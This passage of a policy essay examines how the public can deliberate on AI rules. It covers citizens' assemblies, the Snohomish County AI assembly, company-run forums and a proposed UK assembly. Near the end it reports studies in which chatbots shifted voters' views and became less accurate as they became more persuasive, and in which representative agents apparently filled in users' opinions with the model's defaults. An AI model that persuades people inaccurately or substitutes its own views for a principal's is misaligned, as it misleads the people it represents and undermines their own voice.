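| Form | Who takes part | Who sets the question | What information they get | Who must respond |
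|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultation | Anyone who hears about it and has time | The ministry or agency | A paper from the same body | The agency, usually in writing |
| Legislative hearing | Witnesses the committee invites, sometimes members of the public | The committee | Testimony | Usually nobody |
| Citizens' assembly | Residents picked by lot | Usually the sponsor | Briefings and experts, over several days | Whoever promised to beforehand |
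| Company-run forum | A recruited sample, often from several countries | The company, often with a university | A briefing and an expert panel | Nobody, unless the company binds itself |
| Referendum | Any voter | A legislature, or campaigners with enough signatures | Campaign advertising, sometimes an official guide | The government, if the result is binding |

Consultations and hearings are cheap, and they can bring out facts officials lack, such as San Francisco's complaints about driverless taxis getting in the way of fire crews. But the people who attend tend to have a direct interest or free time.

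Californians have already held a binding vote that covered automated decisions, though many probably did not notice that part. In November 2020, about 56% of voters approved Proposition 24, a long privacy law that required a new agency to regulate how businesses use automated decision-making. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, led the campaign and paid for most of it. The agency finished its rules in 2025, after narrowing them to systems that replace or nearly replace human decisions, and businesses have until January 2027 to comply. Voters could only accept or reject a text that someone else had written, and the hardest definitions were left to officials.

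### Choosing people by lot

A citizens' assembly is a mini-public that meets for several days and writes recommendations. Organisers usually send invitations to thousands of random addresses, then pick members at random from the people who reply, using quotas so that the group resembles the population.

The second draw is necessary because volunteers are not typical of the population. Suppose a third of a county's adults have degrees, but 200 of the 300 people who volunteer do. An assembly of 40 that matches the county needs about 13 graduates and 27 others, so each graduate who volunteered has a 6.5% chance of a seat and each non-graduate has a 27% chance. These quotas make the assembly more typical of the county but give volunteers unequal chances. In 2021 Bailey Flanigan and colleagues published a method, now used for real assemblies, that keeps those chances as equal as the quotas allow.

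Quotas for age, sex and education do not guarantee a balance of opinion. If 30% of a county distrusts AI, a random group of 40 would contain 12 such people on average, but chance could easily produce 7 or 17. People who distrust AI may also be more or less likely than others to reply to an invitation. Organisers can correct for this by asking volunteers a question from a national survey and setting quotas for the answers. Climate Assembly UK did this in 2020 with a question about concern over climate change.

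They also have to check that the information is balanced. Usually, a panel of people who disagree approves the briefing and the list of speakers, and members are asked afterwards whether they thought the information was fair. Members can only judge what they heard, so an outside evaluator should also look for arguments the organisers left out.

### Embryos and crops

The first baby conceived outside the body was born in England in 1978. In 1982 the British government asked a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on what the law should allow. Ministers chose its sixteen members, who included doctors, lawyers and a theologian, so it was not a cross-section of the public. But hundreds of organisations and individuals responded to its call for evidence.

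Warnock's committee could not settle whether an embryo has a right to life. In 1984 it proposed allowing scientists to experiment on embryos under licence for up to 14 days after fertilisation, and making it a crime to continue after that. At about 15 days a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, after which an embryo can hardly ever split into twins. Warnock accepted that the limit could have been set at a different day, but she wanted a definite one that anyone could check by counting the days.

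Three members opposed all embryo research. In February 1985, MPs voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have largely stopped it, but the bill ran out of time. Scientists and patients then campaigned for research, and medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing scheme. In April 1990, the House of Commons supported research up to 14 days by 364 to 193. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of that year made the limit law, and it stayed in force for more than three decades.

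*GM Nation?*, the British government's debate on genetically modified crops, involved far more people. Over six weeks in the summer of 2003, more than 600 meetings took place and about 37,000 people returned questionnaires. Most respondents were hostile to the crops, and more than half never wanted them grown in Britain. But anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a form, and campaigners had a strong incentive to do so. Researchers who evaluated the debate also surveyed a representative sample and found more opponents than supporters, but many people were undecided. The organisers had also convened 77 people without strong ties to either side for closer discussion. These participants were less hostile than the people who returned questionnaires, but they became more worried as they learned more.

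The government replied in March 2004. It refused a general ban and said it would judge each crop separately. It opposed growing the modified beet and oilseed rape it had tested, because field trials had found harm to wildlife, but it approved one type of maize with conditions. The manufacturer, Bayer, withdrew the maize within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. The field trials, whose results came out only after the debate had ended, seem to have influenced the decision more than the debate did.

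Neither Warnock's committee nor the participants in *GM Nation?* were representative, so representativeness can't explain why the committee had more effect. The committee had two years, and it proposed a rule that Parliament could enact and an authority to enforce it. *GM Nation?* described public feeling, and European law left ministers little room to ban a crop without evidence of harm. Scientists also supported Warnock's proposal because they preferred a limit to a ban. Two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most, but organisers can look for all of them in advance.

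Citizens' assemblies have a similarly mixed record. In Ireland, 99 people picked by lot recommended in 2017 that the law allow abortion. A parliamentary committee took up their report, and the next year 66.4% of voters agreed to change the constitution. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-person climate assembly "without filter". The members later rated his government's handling of the proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average.

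### Snohomish County

The best recent test of public debate on AI took place in Snohomish County, which lies north of Seattle and has more than 870,000 people. Local reporters had used public records to show that city officials in the area were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy. In July 2025 the county council voted 3–1 to hold an assembly on how the county should use AI, according to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026). A Republican, Nate Nehring, and a Democrat, Jared Mead, sponsored the proposal.

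Civic Genius, a programme of the National Civic League, ran the assembly with money from five foundations. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* explains that it posted 15,000 letters to random addresses and used software to draw a representative group from the replies. It also had about 250 invitations hand-delivered to social services and care providers to reach people without a permanent address. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* says that 40 residents deliberated, but *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that organisers selected 40, 32 came on the first day, and 29 took part in the final vote. Losing 11 of 40 people can make a carefully drawn group much less representative, especially if those with the least spare time drop out. Members received $500 for about 40 hours, which is less than the state's minimum wage, although the organisers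 also provided childcare.

The assembly met over three weekends in May and June 2026. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) describes members' surprise at a list of tools the county already used, including licence plate readers and a program that suggests what emergency call handlers should ask. "Why are we here if they're already using this?" one asked. Members heard from academics, company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway, but not from anyone who worked for the county, because the county executive had kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. That was a mistake, since members had to write rules for these tools without questioning the people who use them.

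One group in the assembly proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, while others wanted a limit nearer 5%. Each recommendation needed 80% support, and 35 of more than 50 got it. The assembly wanted humans to make all final decisions, and the county to tell residents whenever they are dealing with AI. If an algorithm's result harms a resident, the assembly wanted an employee to check it by hand and offer an appeal. Members also proposed an oversight board of experts, residents and county staff to classify systems by risk and plan audits.

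The proposal with the most at stake for county workers was that the county not use AI to replace whole departments or types of job. It got 79% of the vote, which is 23 votes if all 29 members voted, one short of the 24 it needed. The final report still listed it as having "broad support", along with several dozen other proposals that more than half the members had backed. A high threshold prevents a narrow majority from speaking for everyone, but it also lets six of the 29 members block a proposal.

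The assembly's scope also caused friction. Jessica Rhodes, a member who works at an elementary school, complained that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental cost of data centres. Jillian Youngblood, the director of Civic Genius, replied that the assembly had to address a specific question for the council (Sanford, 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county’s AI policies*). Rhodes and a few others wrote their own environmental proposals, which the facilitators agreed to attach as an appendix.

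Members presented their report to the council on 8 July, and the council recognised their work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*). Mead had said beforehand that the council probably could not adopt everything, but that he would be disappointed if it just filed the recommendations away. Almost five months later, there were no news reports that it had adopted any of them. The council did pause data centre development for at least six months (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*). But it decided this in June, before receiving the assembly's report, so the pause is not evidence that the assembly changed anything.

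The council's promise was fairly weak. The National Civic League says only that the council would formally receive the recommendations. The Herald expected the council to explain which proposals it would carry out and why, and Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, an article written with AI help, says that the council had agreed to respond. None of these accounts mentions a deadline. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* names FIDE North America, a group that promotes such assemblies, as both an adviser on the design and the evaluator, so the group will partly be evaluating its own advice.

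Governments can write AI rules without an assembly. Los Angeles County's supervisors approved a policy on 17 November that covers systems the county builds, buys or uses through other companies, according to MyNewsLA's *LA County Supervisors Approve AI Policy* (2026). Washington State's legislature set up a task force on AI, which made eleven recommendations over two years. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General reports that lawmakers introduced bills on eight of them, though not every bill becomes law. The task force ran longer than the assembly and had the advantage of reporting to the legislature that had asked for its advice.

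### A public role at the United Nations

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, is the nearest thing to a forum for public debate above the level of counties and states, but governments dominate it. *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance*, from the British campaign group Connected by Data, sets out a campaign to give the public a regular part in it through a global citizens' assembly and many local ones. The campaign's supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and organisations in India, Uganda and Senegal, and Connected by Data runs its secretariat for now.

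The campaign published a white paper around the time of the Geneva meeting and sent recommendations for the next meeting at the end of July. In September it held workshops to develop a toolkit for communities to run their own assemblies. These local assemblies are more modest than the global one that Landemore and Tang propose, which would set the pace of AI development, and they are more likely to happen soon. They would also have less to influence, because the Dialogue does not make binding rules. A community in Kampala could deliberate well and have its views summarised for diplomats without changing the software its own government buys. The local assemblies may therefore do more good if they report to city councils and ministries as well as to the UN.

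### When a company asks

AI companies can change their products faster than legislatures can pass laws, so public input to a company could in principle take effect quickly. There are a few documented examples.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. About half of the resulting ideas overlapped with the principles Anthropic had already written. The researchers trained one experimental model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, and the first showed less social bias on a standard test. In March 2024 Anthropic said it had added a principle from this exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used to train Claude 3.

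OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to experiment with democratic input. In August 2025 it published a comparison between the views of about 1,000 people around the world and its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The views mostly matched the document. Where they differed, the company rewrote some passages and declined or postponed other changes.

Meta's forums have involved more people and more discussion, but their effect is harder to trace. CDDRL reports what participants in the 2024 forum thought of nineteen proposals about AI agents, but names no product that Meta changed as a result. Democracy Technologies, which observed the 2023 forum, found that some participants were unsure why Meta was consulting them or what would happen to their answers. Meta had not committed in advance to any particular follow-up, and staff from Meta and Stanford had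 chosen the topics together.

Critics call this kind of exercise "participation-washing", a term that Mona Sloane and colleagues applied to machine learning in 2020. They object that a company asks the public about details and then presents the whole product as democratic. Canning Malkin, a researcher who studies global citizens' assemblies, told Democracy Technologies that the choice of topics raises the question of who holds power. She made a similar complaint about governments, saying that they limit how far deliberation can go before anyone has selected the participants.

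Meta's Kris Rose, who helped run the forums, agreed it was fair to ask whether the company would use the results, and said that "the commitment is very real". He also argued that products can only benefit from a wider range of views. He is probably right, and Meta has asked people in Nigeria and Turkey about agents, which few governments have done. But the changes that Anthropic and OpenAI documented affect how a chatbot answers and do not limit what an agent may do unattended. When Anthropic stopped asking Claude Code users to approve every action, it justified the new default with usage data and its own tests.

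Companies can choose to bind themselves to an outside body's decisions. Meta has promised to follow its Oversight Board's rulings on whether particular posts should stay up, unless doing so would break the law. The board is an outside body that Meta pays for through a trust. Meta treats the board's wider recommendations as advice, and was criticised in 2023 for not suspending Cambodia's then prime minister as the board had recommended. An AI company could make a similar promise about one setting, such as the largest payment an agent may make without asking, and let a public forum choose it.

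### Sending an AI to the debate

Assemblies are slow and expensive, and even a large one leaves out nearly everyone. AI can help with some of the work. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues found that people in small British groups preferred group statements written by an AI mediator to those written by human mediators. Software can also moderate discussions. But at Meta's 2023 forum, Democracy Technologies saw participants sit in silence because they did not realise they could give up the rest of their speaking time, which a human moderator would have told them.

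A more radical idea is to let AI agents deliberate in place of the people they represent. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, tested agents that interview a person and then argue on that person's behalf in a group. In the first experiment, agents representing invented people discussed rules for swarms of AI agents 1,000 times. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. Real people seldom agree so easily, so the researchers switched to a task in which agents had to divide a fixed budget among four priorities.

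They measured each person's influence by how closely the final budget matched the one she wanted. Suppose she wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40, and half of that is 20, so the match is 80 out of 100. Over 5,947 discussions, invented people had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their demands in numbers. Agents that spoke later did better, and so did agents that ran on Anthropic's Claude, while those on a model from the French company Mistral did worse. People's influence therefore depended partly on which model they used, whereas in an election no one can make her vote count for more by buying a better tool.

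The researchers then asked 746 real people to try three methods: joining a discussion themselves, sending an agent, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to take part themselves, though agents came fairly close. On a scale where the single AI's average score is 0 and personal participation's is 100, agents scored 68 for satisfaction and 82 for fairness. However, people who took part themselves were talking to four AI agents rather than to other people, so the study does not compare agents with a real assembly. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify what people say, not to replace them.

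*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that tried the idea with less supervision. An agent learns its user's views in an interview, then joins discussions by itself and ranks possible joint statements. Users get a weekly email about something their agent did and can correct it. Opinions that agents wrote from memory resembled each other more than opinions they wrote after interviewing their users on the topic (an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649, where 1 means identical). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the gap suggests that agents may partly fill in their users' opinions with what the language model would have written anyway. Longer user profiles did not make the opinions more distinctive.

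Chatbots can also change the views of the people they are meant to help. In experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues published in 2025, talking to a chatbot that argued for a candidate moved opposing voters toward that candidate by up to about 4 points out of 100 in the United States, and by about 10 in Canada and Poland. The same year, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An assembly that let members question a chatbot about machine autonomy would have to ask who had trained it, since most of the best models come from companies that sell agents.

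A person who sends an AI agent to argue about how far machines should act alone has already accepted one answer, and people who object to such agents would be missing from the discussion. On the five-role scale, she is an observer. A more defensible use comes from Anthis and colleagues, who suggest that agents could consider private information that companies and governments cannot share widely, such as the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's assessment of its research. But a person who is not allowed to see the evidence cannot tell whether her agent judged it as she would have. For this subject in particular, AI should translate, summarise and look things up, and people should argue and vote.

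### A debate on machine autonomy

A national debate would work best if it fed into decisions that somebody already has to make. Britain has several. A minister can define "meaningful human involvement" in automated decisions, the government is writing safety principles for self-driving vehicles, and English law often leaves the user to pay for an AI agent's mistakes. An assembly there could answer four questions:

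- Which decisions by public bodies should never take effect until a person has judged the case?
- May self-driving vehicles make any group of road users less safe if they reduce deaths overall and, if so, by how much?
- How much time, information and authority must a reviewer have before an organisation can say that a human made the decision?
- Up to what amount should the seller of an AI agent refund a mistaken purchase, if customers have to pay more for the service?

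Weapons and the pace of AI research would need a separate debate, because Britain cannot settle either issue on its own and much of the evidence is secret.

**Participants.** Organisers should recruit 138 people to finish with about 100, in case they lose as large a share as Snohomish did. Quotas should cover age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and attitude to AI. The organisers should pay members at least the minimum wage and cover childcare. Benefit claimants, blind pedestrians and professional drivers are too few to be sure of being selected, so they should help to word the questions and tell the assembly about their experience in whatever way they choose. Members and a control group should answer a survey before and after the assembly, as in a Deliberative Poll.

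Assembly members need error rates for real systems, the number of cases each reviewer handles, and the results of tests with planted mistakes. They should also see estimates of the harm delay causes. The officials who run the systems must answer questions in person. A panel with opposing views should approve the briefing, and any panelist who is overruled should be able to add a page of objections. Companies could testify but not fund the assembly or choose its speakers.

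**Timetable.** The whole process could take about a year:

| Months | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Parliament agrees the terms; the public suggests changes to the questions; organisers draw the members |
| 4–7 | The assembly meets for five weekends, the first of them only to learn and to request more evidence |
| 8 | It publishes its recommendations with the exact vote on each, so that 79% does not count as a failure |
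| 9–11 | The named bodies reply |
| 12 | The House of Commons debates the replies and votes |

A year is a long time compared with the gap between new models, so members should write rules about error rates, reviewers and refunds that would still make sense as machines improve. They could also name the evidence that would justify reopening a question, such as a sharp rise in injuries to cyclists.

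Before anyone is invited to take part, Parliament should pass a short law that names who must respond to the debate's recommendations. The ministers responsible for data protection, transport and consumer law would each have three months to accept, amend or reject every recommendation in their area, with reasons and a date for action. The Information Commissioner's Office would have to do the same for its guidance on human review. Companies that sell automated systems to the state could take on a similar duty as a condition of their contracts. A minister could still reject everything, as an elected government should be able to, but each rejection would go to a separate vote in the Commons, with each MP's vote recorded by name.
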